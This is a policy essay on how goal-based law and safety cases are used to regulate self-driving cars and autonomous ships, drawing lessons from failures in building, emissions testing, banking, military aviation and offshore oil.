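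This benchmark depends on technology. If automatic braking makes human drivers safer, the required level of safety rises without any change to the law. That may be desirable, but regulators would have to decide whether to compare a driverless car with a person in the newest car or in a typical older one. If most cars eventually drive themselves, the few remaining human drivers may be a poor sample for setting the benchmark.

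A comparison with people also works best if machines fail in roughly the same ways. James cites the safety engineer Philip Koopman, who argues that a driverless car could have a better average record than humans and still make catastrophic mistakes that no competent person would make. Companies may then focus on whichever figure makes them look safe. In California, they report how often a human has to take over from a self-driving car during testing. Some boast of thousands of miles between interventions, but the figure depends on how aggressively a company tests and which interventions it counts.

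NCC Group advised the British government to require instead that vehicles avoid unsafe states and fail predictably within their operational design domain, the conditions their makers designed them for. This would remove the comparison with people, but the government would still need to decide how much risk to accept. NCC Group also wanted the safety principles to reflect wider aims, including accessibility for disabled and elderly people and lower carbon emissions. Others might consider these aims worthwhile but unrelated to safety.

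Performance requirements can also contain hidden assumptions, as Bennett Moses's collision rule did. In *Wood v. General Motors* (1988), a US court remarked that requiring a driver to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring a vehicle to have lights. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, criticises the remark as unimaginative because technology may one day offer a cheaper solution. But both requirements assume that a person needs to see the road.

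The duty in the 1974 Act has lasted better because it does not refer to any particular machine or to human performance, but it is also less definite. When Ragnar Löfstedt reviewed the legislation for the British government in 2011, he found it broadly fit for purpose, but many businesses were unsure what "reasonably practicable" required of them. Removing the benchmark can make a goal more durable, but it leaves more for others to decide.

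### Detail returns as guidance

Regulators and companies supply much of the detail that legislators leave out. Decker describes how regulators turn broad goals back into something close to rules by publishing guidelines, following their previous decisions and offering "safe harbours", which are methods they promise to accept. Companies also settle on a shared interpretation of a goal, which eventually affects their behaviour as much as a rule would.

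In 2011, for example, the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales replaced many detailed rules with ten broad principles and a set of required outcomes, such as giving clients information suited to their needs. It also published examples of behaviour that would tend to show compliance, which solicitors were free to ignore. Some treated them as rules anyway, and the regulator attributed this partly to their legal training. In 2014 the regulator's handbook was still more than 400 pages long. The Financial Services Authority, which formerly regulated British finance, explained its broad principles in so many speeches and policy documents that companies examined each one for signs of a change in approach.

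Premise 2 is therefore only partly right. Technical detail is still needed after it is taken out of a statute, and guidance can also go out of date, though outdated guidance is usually easier to work around. An employer who does not follow an Approved Code of Practice can still show that another method complies with the law, whereas a carmaker that wanted to replace mirrors with cameras had no such option under the American standard.

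That advantage depends on the regulator accepting other methods. If it recognises only the method in its guidance, the guidance works like a prescriptive rule, although no legislature has approved it. Using another method can also be expensive, because the company has to produce its own analysis while competitors follow the code. Small companies are likely to find this hardest. Löfstedt's review included estimates that small companies spent almost six times as much per employee on workplace risk assessments as large organisations did.

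## How a self-driving vehicle or an autonomous ship is approved against a goal

Premise 3 of the proposal is that assessors can reliably judge whether a goal has been met, even though they cannot simply measure it. Regulators have chosen the safety case as their main method for self-driving cars. The manufacturer writes the safety case, and the assessor looks for faults in it.

### A safety case for one pedestrian at night

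A safety case consists of claims, arguments that the claims are true, and evidence for each step of the arguments. A real safety case for a driverless car covers a great many hazards, but the following example covers only one and uses invented numbers.

A manufacturer claims that its car, travelling at 50 km/h on an unlit city street, will stop for a pedestrian crossing ahead. The manufacturer divides this claim into parts that can be checked separately: the car must notice the person, start braking, and come to rest before it reaches them. At 50 km/h the car covers almost 14 metres a second, so if the software takes half a second to react, the car travels 7 metres before it brakes. Braking on a dry road at 6 metres per second squared takes another 16 metres. The car therefore needs 23 metres to stop, and the claim is true if it always notices the person from further away than that.

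For evidence, the manufacturer supplies measurements of the brakes and the results of 200 track tests, in which the car always detected a dummy in dark clothing from at least 60 metres away. It adds 50,000 simulated crossings with people walking at different speeds and angles. To check that the simulation resembles reality, the manufacturer also compares the simulated detection distances with those on the track.

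The assessor then asks about rain. On a wet road the car brakes at only 4 metres per second squared and needs 31 metres to stop. The manufacturer's own records show that heavy rain cuts the detection distance to 35 metres, which leaves a margin of 4 metres. The assessor also notices in the test logs that the software sometimes takes an extra half second to respond to a person pushing a bicycle. That adds 7 metres, bringing the stopping distance to 38 metres, so the car would hit the person.

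The manufacturer could fix this part of the argument by improving the software, excluding heavy rain at night from the operational design domain, or making the car slow to 40 km/h in heavy rain. At that speed, the car would stop within 27 metres even with the hesitation.

If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead, a car travelling at 50 km/h cannot stop in time, however good its sensors are. The manufacturer might make the car slow down beside parked vans, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable because a careful human driver could not do better. The assessor can check the arithmetic but must judge whether that risk is acceptable.

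If neither the manufacturer nor the assessor thinks of the bicycle, the safety case looks complete but the car is still dangerous. Manufacturers have an incentive not to look too hard for such gaps, and a safety case can end up confirming what its writers already believe, as happened with the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft.

### The UN rules on automated driving

The UN forum adopted two nearly identical texts in June 2026 because countries belong to two different agreements. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that lets each country decide how much of the text to put into its own law.

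Both texts set the goal that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The requirements under that goal are also qualitative. For example, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and if a collision is unavoidable, the system must try to make it less severe. Sidley examined the draft and found no numerical performance thresholds and no requirement to use a particular technology. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the texts rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of cars in use, as recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026).

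A manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of processes for finding and controlling risks from development until the cars are retired. This system must have regular internal and external audits. The manufacturer must also test the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and show that the simulations are realistic enough to support its conclusions. It brings this evidence together in the safety case. Once the cars are in use, the manufacturer has to monitor them, report dangerous events to the authorities and apply what it learns. Each car also carries a recorder for safety data.

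These duties partly make up for one another's weaknesses. In the pedestrian example, an auditor could ask how the company decides which situations to test, and might discover that nobody had considered people with bicycles. If the auditor missed this too, reports of near misses could reveal the problem once the cars were on the road, though perhaps only after someone had been hurt.

Authorities can also run their own tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed guidance that would let the assessor choose scenarios inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it. This offers some protection against a manufacturer that tests only the situations its car handles well.

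The texts leave "unreasonable risk" to judgement. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to make such a requirement more concrete: giving manufacturers metrics and checklists, or defining "safety" and "risk" more precisely. The UN is writing a separate guidance document that mostly asks manufacturers to explain their own choices. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, one proposed passage lets them decide how to apply the idea of a competent and careful driver, for instance by comparison with a model driver or a list of good behaviours, without ranking these approaches. Another proposed passage covers how many tests are "sufficient" to show that a car responds safely when it can no longer drive normally. The Commission removed a reference to statistical methods from that passage and encouraged manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios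 they chose.

In May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals among the "other road users" that a car must take into account. Some other experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision.

With so much left to judgement, two authorities are likely to disagree sometimes about the same car. Under the 1958 agreement, one country's approval normally counts in the others, so a manufacturer has reason to apply to the most lenient authority. In January 2026 the Swiss representative asked whether the draft's expertise requirements for authorities would also apply to countries that accept approvals granted elsewhere. The British representative replied that they would apply only to authorities that grant approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Countries without their own experts will have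 to trust the authority that examined the car.

China's representative told the same meeting that the corresponding Chinese regulation would follow the global text but contain additional and more detailed provisions, in keeping with the country's regulatory system. Cars sold in China, at least, will therefore have to meet detailed requirements that the UN negotiators left out.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most companies that sell cars in the United States, wrote that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess these safety cases in the depth the draft expects. It pointed out that the draft did not specify what qualifications independent reviewers need, or whether they must come from outside the company. The draft also had no deadline for a decision and no appeals procedure. The Alliance would like less oversight before cars go on sale, so it has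 reason to stress these problems, but it supported adopting the text. The RDW's approval of Tesla's software shows that at least one authority can examine a complex driving system in detail, though that system still relied on a human driver as the main safeguard.

British officials found a more basic problem after the vote. In September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, they listed requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. Governments can amend the regulation to fix these mismatches, but until they do, assessors in different countries will have to work out for themselves how to check some of the requirements.

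### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain adds a national decision to the international one. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle needs type approval and then "authorisation". Before authorising a vehicle, the government must be satisfied that it can drive itself safely and legally on British roads. In assessing safety, the government must pay particular attention to a Statement of Safety Principles. The Act requires these principles to be designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall.

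The draft of June 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), contains ten principles. In shortened form, a self-driving vehicle should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. anticipate hazards and respond to them
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone, without shifting too much risk onto any one group
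7. interact safely with other road users, particularly the most vulnerable
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design
10. suit the territory where it operates.

The last principle also limits how manufacturers may compare their cars with human drivers. The human drivers must be representative of British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, so a manufacturer could not make its car look good by comparing it with all drivers, including drunk drivers.

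There is no agreed definition of a careful and competent driver. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a summary of 80 responses to a call for evidence, includes objections that human drivers are a poorly defined or unambitious benchmark. Most respondents described careful driving through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and avoiding harsh braking, and many of the behaviours they named for a higher standard were the same. For automated lane-keeping systems, the RDW is considering a more definite benchmark, which is a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. An assessor can compare a car's driving with what examiners expect, though examiners developed those expectations for people.

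The department also considered a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It decided against one because early British fleets will be too small to provide statistically meaningful results. The right benchmark would vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions, which makes local comparisons unreliable. Crash figures also arrive too late for the initial decision about whether to allow a vehicle on the road.

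The department therefore plans to assess behaviour, and reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as such drivers. This inference is plausible for people, who usually drive much the same way after a driving test as during it, but software can handle every situation an examiner tests and then fail in one that no human would find difficult. Koopman had the same concern about averages. Some respondents suggested that authorities should instead check for good engineering practice before deployment and compare vehicles with human drivers later, once there was enough data. That would bring authorisation closer to management-based regulation.

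Other critics thought the government relied too heavily on manufacturers' safety cases, with too little independent scrutiny, and contrasted this with how it regulates medicines. The Act lets the government monitor vehicles after authorisation and penalise companies. These powers help with problems that appear in use, but they do not make the original judgement more reliable.

### How many miles would prove it

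The department's point about small fleets follows from a calculation. Suppose that a type of car causes deaths independently of one another, at an average rate of *r* per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without causing a death is about e^(−*rn*). To rule out a rate of *r* or higher at 95% confidence, a company needs enough miles without a death to bring this chance down to 5%. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3, so the company needs about 3/*r* miles.

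If the limit is one death per 100 million miles, the company needs 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 500 cars, each driving 60,000 miles a year, would take ten years. If one death occurred, the company would need about 470 million miles to reach the same conclusion. If the limit were twice as strict, all these distances would double.

Waymo had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver by January 2025, according to company research cited by the Department for Transport. Even with no deaths, that distance would be enough only to rule out a rate above about five deaths per 100 million miles. Less severe crashes are much more common, so the same mileage can support conclusions about them. Waymo reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Separate research on insurance claims, which also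 used Waymo's data, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. This is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than average drivers where they operate, though the department points out that the evidence concerns one company in another country.

The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same, although its software may change every month. Miles driven with an old version count as evidence for a new one only if the versions are similar enough, and someone has to argue that they are. Frequent changes therefore make statistical proof harder to obtain, so regulators must rely even more on the safety case.

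More frequent warning signs, such as near misses and driving too close to the vehicle ahead, could provide evidence sooner. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on these signs, based on data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This means that, if one crash and one stretch of normal driving were chosen at random, the distance could be used to identify the crash correctly about 88% of the time. However, the data came from human drivers, and a machine's rare fatal mistakes might not resemble its more common near misses.

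### Why American law asks for objective tests

The United States helped write the global text but would have trouble adopting it as a vehicle standard. American law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective, which in practice means that different people can repeat a test and get the same result. Carmakers certify their own cars, so they must be able to tell from the standard whether a car complies.

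When NHTSA asked for comments on the UN draft, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that the competent and careful driver is not an objective benchmark, and that an absolute ban on causing collisions doesn't account for blocked sensors or stopping distances. It also objected to the duty to obey traffic rules, because American states and cities write their own, often in wording that requires judgement. The Alliance considered it impracticable to regulate a different software version for each jurisdiction. Encoded traffic rules might reduce this difficulty.

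The Alliance recommended replacing the human benchmark, for now, with the absence of unreasonable risk. That standard is no easier to measure, though it allows for some unavoidable collisions. The Alliance also objected that the draft was too prescriptive, for example in requiring documentation of the qualifications of individuals who work on simulations. Both complaints have some merit, since the draft was much more exact about paperwork than about how safely a car must drive.

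NHTSA could put the safety case into an ordinary regulation about documents and reporting, which would not have to meet the test for a vehicle standard. The Alliance prefers this, and argues that NHTSA has no legal power to approve cars before they go on sale. NHTSA would then audit the safety case, but a poor one would not by itself keep a car off the market. Sidley thinks that the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that cannot adopt a global regulation only has to explain why in writing.

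NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and may include a chapter on safety cases. The public has until July 2027 to comment. In an earlier notice that the Alliance quotes, the agency said that the data and methods needed for performance standards "do not yet exist". The objectivity requirement protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but it also helps explain why no federal standard yet covers how well software drives.

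### Crewless ships with a captain

The IMO adopted its code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code, in May 2026. It applies to cargo ships and, as is usual for the IMO, puts goals above detailed rules. An autonomous or remotely controlled ship must be as safe, secure and clean as people expect a conventional ship to be, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). It must also comply with SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, and the IMO's other binding rules, so the new goals add to existing technical law rather than replace it.

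The IMO calls a ship autonomous if its technology is designed to control actions without human intervention. Yet the code keeps the master, the ship's captain, responsible for the ship at all times, even from land. This responsibility is hard to reconcile with the ship's autonomy if, for example, the ship loses its satellite connection to a master on land for ten minutes while a fishing boat crosses its path. The ship then has to steer itself, while the master remains responsible for a decision they cannot influence.

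The evidence an assessor would look for depends on what the master's responsibility is supposed to achieve. If the master is a safeguard, the shipowner has to show that the connection is reliable, that warnings arrive early enough, and that one person can understand the situation from a screen. If the master is mainly someone to hold accountable, that does little to protect a fishing boat, so the shipowner has to show that the machine can avoid a collision alone. Britain's law on cars instead makes a company answerable for whether an authorised vehicle continues to drive safely, and does not require a human driver to monitor the road.

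The code took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary, so a country can approve an autonomous ship without following it. The IMO plans to collect experience from this voluntary period and start developing a binding version in 2028. It expects to adopt that version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. This is a sensible response to the Collingridge dilemma because authorities can try out the goals on real ships before they become compulsory.

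### What the timetables show

None of these instruments was quick to produce.

| Instrument | Preparation | Milestone in 2026 | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | About ten years, including five years of drafting | UN vote in June | Late January 2027, unless too many countries object |
| British safety principles | A four-year legal review, then an Act in 2024 | Draft in June | Guide decisions on authorisation once final |
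| MASS Code | Nearly a decade | Adoption in May | Voluntary since July 2026, binding from 2032 if the IMO keeps to its plan |

The UN regulation will still fail if more than a fifth of the countries in the 1958 agreement object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to the United Nations (2026). Countries that use the global version have to write or amend their own laws. In *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles*, Vorano (2026) expects Canada to spend the next few years doing this.

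Governments evidently took a long time to agree even though the regulation left out numerical thresholds, but the law held up the technology for less than the full ten years. François Guichard, a UN official who worked on the regulation, told Xinhua that it breaks a "deadlock" in automated driving (*UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026). But in 2024 the UN described fully autonomous cars as still years away, and The Star's *UN* (2024) attributed the slow progress to safety concerns and development costs. The UN said then that the rules could be ready by mid-2026, and its negotiators met that date.

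Goal-based law should save more time later, if new technology can come into use without another amendment. Regulation 185 already faces a test of this. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN group consider whether end-to-end systems like Tesla's need separate requirements. Japan was concerned that it is hard to see how such a system reaches its decisions, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. A few months earlier, the engineering association SAE had proposed draft guidance on the regulation that would require manufacturers to analyse the root cause of any collision involving the system during approval testing. The regulation does not specify a technology, but an assessor who followed that guidance would expect a kind of explanation that end-to-end systems are bad at providing.

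Governments are also preparing corrections to more specific provisions. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC want to change the rule for how a car hands control back to a person. Instead of having to touch the steering wheel, the person would have to be in a position to operate the controls. The UN group has drawn up a work plan for 2026 to 2028. The FIA, the international motoring federation, describes the regulations in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as the start of a framework that will need further refinement.

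For a company that updates its software every month, how long an authority takes to approve a new version may matter more than how long governments take to amend the regulation. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned that extensive documentation can freeze a design and slow improvements. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that authorities examine how a company develops, tests and changes its AI models, so that each model update would not need a new approval. Updates could then reach cars much sooner, but the authority would be judging the company's process and might never examine the version on the road.

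## How goal-based regulation has worked and failed in other industries

No country has used safety cases for driverless cars long enough to learn how well assessors judge them. But governments have relied on broad goals and expert judgement for decades in building, banking, military aviation and offshore oil. Most of what researchers know about the results comes from case studies. Coglianese (2017) wrote in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that the arguments for performance-based rules were still largely theoretical, and that there was little empirical research on their strengths and weaknesses. Investigators also write more about disasters than about uneventful years, so the record may make the approach look worse than it is.

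### New Zealand's leaking homes

In January 1993 New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a code that stated what a building had to achieve. The government hoped that builders would innovate and become more productive. They could still follow an approved method, or propose an "alternative solution" and use tests, expert advice or comparisons with approved methods to show that it met the code. A local council or a private certifier then decided whether the building complied. The UN now expects something similar of carmakers and approval authorities.

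A Mediterranean style of house became popular soon afterwards. These houses had no eaves to keep rain off the walls, and their outer skin was often fibre cement or plaster-coated polystyrene. Many had no cavity behind the skin to drain water, and from 1995 builders often used untreated timber for the frame. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean. Wind drove rain into the cracks and joints of these houses, and the trapped water rotted their frames.

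According to *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012), people in the industry had made these changes at different times and for different reasons. Each change removed one of the defences that had kept conventional houses dry, and nobody foresaw what would happen when all of them were gone. The *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) observed that large building companies that used tried and tested designs generally avoided the problem.

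An assessor who asked for evidence that the whole wall would stay dry might have found the flaw. May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, explains why so few did. Many private certifiers were poorly trained, the regulator gave them little guidance on new methods, and the law did not require inspections during construction. Councils had to accept private certifiers' approvals, and some councils were lenient with builders to attract development. Developers could therefore choose a lenient council or certifier, and May describes the result as a "race to the bottom". Carmakers that can apply to any authority under the UN's 1958 agreement have a similar incentive to choose a lenient one.

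The accounting firm PwC estimated in 2009 that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes were affected. Its consensus figure was 42,000, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices, or about NZ$270,000 per home. Brian Easton, in *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience*, treated the NZ$11.3 billion as the lowest of several estimates, which ran as high as NZ$33 billion.

The new code may have made building cheaper, so judging whether it was a mistake means weighing those savings against the repair bills. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* tries to do this. Building prices doubled between 1991 and 2008, so the repair bill of NZ$11.3 billion becomes NZ$5.6 billion in 1991 prices. Much of the repair work came many years later, and discounting it at 8% a year leaves NZ$1.9 billion. Layton then subtracts an allowance for homes that would have leaked under the old rules too, removes sales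 tax and adds something for buildings other than homes, which brings the cost to about NZ$1.43 billion. Builders put up NZ$77 billion worth of buildings between 1993 and 2005. Layton concludes that the code could have been worth the cost if it raised their productivity by more than about 1.8%.

This comparison makes the code look better than it should, because Layton discounts the repairs but not the buildings. Discounting both the same way, and assuming a steady pace of building, raises the break-even gain to about 3.5%. The code may still have achieved that, but Layton says the real gain is hard to quantify. His total also leaves out the harm to people who lived with fungal growth and financial strain.

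May thinks homes would also have leaked under the old rules, but that officials would very likely have dealt with the problem before it became a crisis. Vancouver had similar trouble with cladding, and the authorities there banned the method until the Canadian code was updated. In New Zealand, approvals were spread across councils and private certifiers. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* blames weak feedback from local authorities and a lack of clear responsibility for spotting failures. The UN rules on automated driving are better in this respect because they require manufacturers to monitor their cars and report dangerous events.

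Parliament replaced the Act in 2004. Peter Mumford's *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* describes the new system as still performance-based but more conservative. Hunn's group had recommended something similar, with more prescriptive approved methods inside the existing framework. Yet new homes continued to leak. In *Industry perceptions of weathertightness failure in residential construction* (2020), a study by the building research organisation BRANZ, people in the industry described problems that the researchers attributed to a "systems failure". More prescription evidently did not make up for poor coordination and workmanship.

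New Zealand is still debating who should pay for the rot. Homeowners could recover the full cost from any party partly at fault. Many of the building companies had disappeared by the time the rot appeared, so councils paid most of it. A bill introduced in June 2026 would make each party liable only for its own share, according to MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Building Amendment Bill* (2026). Councils would lose less money by approving a bad building, and owners would depend more on the builder's insurance. Any country that lets companies make their own case for safety has to decide who pays when an assessor accepts a bad one.

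### Volkswagen and the test that cars could recognise

Unlike the New Zealand code, which left too much to untrained judgement, American limits on diesel emissions left very little to judgement, but manufacturers got round them anyway. A car passed if it emitted less than a fixed amount of nitrogen oxides in a laboratory test. Volkswagen installed software that recognised the test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road. About 590,000 cars in the United States had such software, and Congressional Research Service (2016) cites a reported 11 million worldwide.

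Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* describes how truck engine makers in the 1990s programmed their engines to meet the emissions limit at the speeds and loads used in the official test. After a while on the open road, the engines switched to a mode that saved fuel and polluted more. They emitted over a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to more than 4,100 deaths. The EPA sued the manufacturers in 1998, and they agreed to pay $83 million. The agency did not announce that its compliance checks would include screening for such software until September 2015, a week after it accused Volkswagen of using it.

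American law also had a broader ban on any device that defeats a car's emission controls. The ban applied to Volkswagen's cars even though they had passed the numerical test. The company pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. The precise test missed this kind of cheating, which the general ban covered without anyone having to describe it in advance.

A self-driving car could pass a fixed set of driving tests in much the same way. This could happen even if its makers didn't intend to cheat, because a neural network trained on the published scenarios could learn to handle those and little else. Letting assessors choose their own scenarios, as the European Commission has proposed, makes it harder to pass this way.

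Companies can also obey a standard in good faith and still defeat its purpose. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (Coglianese, The Regulatory Review, 2017) gives the example of American medicine bottles, which had to be difficult for children to open. Many adults also struggled to open the compliant bottles, so they left them open, and the risk of poisoning rose. Regulators took years to require that adults be able to open the bottles. The first airbag standard used crash-test dummies the size of an average man, and airbags that met it created additional risks for children and smaller adults.

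In both cases, the products did what the regulators had asked, but the goals covered only part of what people cared about, so better inspectors would not have solved the problem. A goal such as "prevent children from being poisoned" would have covered the open bottle, but no laboratory could have tested it directly. The British principle that self-driving vehicles should not shift too much risk onto any one group is meant to avoid the airbag mistake, but it is also harder to measure.

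### British banks before 2008

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) was the best-known advocate of regulating by principle. In April 2007 it published a paper explaining how it would rely more on broad principles, and politicians in the United States and the European Commission praised the idea. That September, customers queued outside branches of Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, to withdraw their savings. Parliament's Treasury Committee later called the episode a "substantial failure of regulation" and thought the FSA had neglected its duty to stop the bank from endangering the wider financial system.

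Many people blamed principles-based regulation, which they came to see as a euphemism for lax regulation. The evidence for this is mixed. Black (2008) reports in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* that the committee's severe criticism concerned a different technique, the FSA's risk-based model. A risk-based regulator gives most of its attention to the companies it thinks need it most, and it can misjudge which ones do whether its rules are vague or exact. The FSA also still had a handbook of several thousand pages. Black (2010) adds in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* that detailed rules did not do particularly well in the crisis either. The FSA nevertheless dropped the label and began using "outcome based regulation" instead.

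Black distinguishes between what is in the rulebook and how the regulator behaves. British Columbia's legislature, for example, passed a principles-based securities law in 2004 that never came into force, but the regulator changed its methods anyway. The quality of supervision may therefore explain more about the results than the wording of the law does.

Principles make good supervision more important. Black considers trust the central difficulty. Principles can help a regulator and a company trust each other, but they work only if there is already a good deal of trust and companies want to do more than the minimum. A bank whose competitors were growing quickly on borrowed money had a strong reason to do only the minimum, and a company racing to put the first driverless taxis in a city may be in the same position.

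### A safety case that nobody used

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 is the most relevant failure for driverless cars, because the aircraft had a safety case. Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Investigators concluded that escaped fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who reviewed the accident for the British government, reported in 2009 that the safety case should have identified this danger.

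The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the safety case only a few years earlier. When it presented the work as finished, about 40% of the hazards were still marked as open and about 30% had not been classified. The Ministry of Defence and its independent adviser accepted it. Haddon-Cave thought everyone involved had treated the safety case as paperwork, because Nimrods had flown for more than thirty years and people assumed they were safe. They wrote the argument to confirm that belief when they should have tried to disprove it.

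The fire hazard came from the original design and from modifications that engineers had made decades before the aircraft had a safety case. The safety case gave people a reason to stop looking for such hazards. Smith mentions Haddon-Cave's concern about "shelf-ware", meaning safety cases that sit unread once they are complete, and suggests that companies should revise them throughout a system's life. Makers of driverless cars would have to do this often, because each software update could invalidate part of the argument. Because their cars are new, they could not rely on a record like the aircraft's thirty years of flying, but millions of uneventful miles might make them similarly complacent.

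### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

Supporters of safety cases often point to the North Sea. On 6 July 1988 a gas leak on the Piper Alpha oil platform caused explosions and a fire that killed 167 people. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. Pipelines from neighbouring platforms kept feeding the fire. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that each operator submit a safety case and that goals replace many of the detailed regulations. The government made safety cases compulsory in 1992.

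No platform disaster on that scale has happened in British waters since. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 people, the presidential commission investigating it recommended that the United States adopt an approach similar to the North Sea safety case.

The absence of another disaster like Piper Alpha is weaker evidence for the reforms than it seems. If such accidents happened once every 30 years on average and the reforms had no effect, the chance of getting through the 34 years from 1992 to 2026 without one would be e^(−34/30), or about 32%. Governments also tend to reform an industry just after its worst year, so the following years would probably look better even without reform.

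Less serious events, such as gas leaks, are frequent enough to count, but operators began to report them systematically only in 1992, on Cullen's recommendation, so there is no good baseline from before the reform. At about the same time, the government moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the HSE. In 1989 it also required emergency shut-off valves on pipelines, a prescriptive rule aimed at what had made the fire so deadly. The safety cases may well have helped, because operators had to think about how one failure could lead to another, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the valves or the new regulator using the accident figures.

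### Uncertainty, and the demand for recipes

Companies most often complain about broad goals because they cannot tell what will satisfy the regulator. Black notes that this uncertainty can defeat the purpose of such goals, because unsure companies tend to choose the most conventional method. She suggests that regulators can publish guidance and be more lenient with companies that made a reasonable effort to interpret a principle correctly. If regulators punish every small breach, companies will demand exact rules for their own protection, and the principles-based approach will fail.

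Leniency is easier to defend when a bank sends customers a badly worded letter than when a car hits someone. Type approval works better for vehicles because regulators decide whether a vehicle complies before it can hurt anyone.

Small companies have a further problem because they can rarely afford to develop and defend their own methods. May lists this as one way performance-based rules could favour large companies, although he treats it as uncertain. Defenders reply that a regulator can publish approved methods alongside its goals. New Zealand did so for many parts of a building, but Hunn's group found too few approved methods for keeping water out, where builders needed them most. A regulator can also write a method only for something it already understands, so until it understands how to make a driverless car safe, a small manufacturer has to construct the whole safety argument itself.

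### Whether regulators know enough

Goal-based regulation requires regulators who can recognise a bad argument. The United States discovered this when it changed its meat inspections in 1997. Until then, inspectors had mainly looked at and smelled carcasses. Under the new system, meat companies identified the points where contamination could occur and planned how to control it, and inspectors checked the plans. According to May, many inspectors lacked the microbiology training to do so. A ConAgra plant had repeated problems from January 2001 until the summer of 2002, when the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an outbreak of *E. coli*. This was management-based regulation, but assessors of a safety case also need to be able to question a company's analysis.

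Close supervision also takes a lot of time. May reports that American inspectors spent about 5,000 hours a year on routine inspections of a typical nuclear plant with two reactors. The design of those reactors changed slowly. An authority that gave even a tenth of that time to every driving system on the market, each with new software every month, would need many more engineers than most authorities have now. NCC Group warned the British government that its certification agencies already had a significant shortage of cybersecurity skills.

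In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that, for the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, regulators with limited expertise are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules for those practices. If so, a lack of expertise is a bigger handicap for prescriptive regulation than for goal-based regulation. They recommend starting with principles, supervising companies closely, urgently building up the regulator's expertise, and introducing more rules as knowledge improves. New Zealand started with principles but did not closely supervise companies or urgently build up its regulator's expertise.

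Their argument depends on the regulator being independent of the companies as well as competent. May (2007), in *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, warns that weak accountability can lead to "subtle forms of regulatory capture", in which a regulator gradually comes to serve the industry. This can happen without bribery. In New Zealand it was enough that developers chose their certifiers and that councils wanted new buildings. A regulator of AI or driverless cars may have to learn the technology from the people it regulates, and would then find it hard to avoid their view of what is safe. Defenders can fairly answer that an agency writing prescriptive rules also depends on the industry for technical advice. But a prescriptive rule is public and applies to everyone, whereas outsiders may never see the argument an assessor accepted when approving a particular car.

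### Gaming, and guidance that hardens

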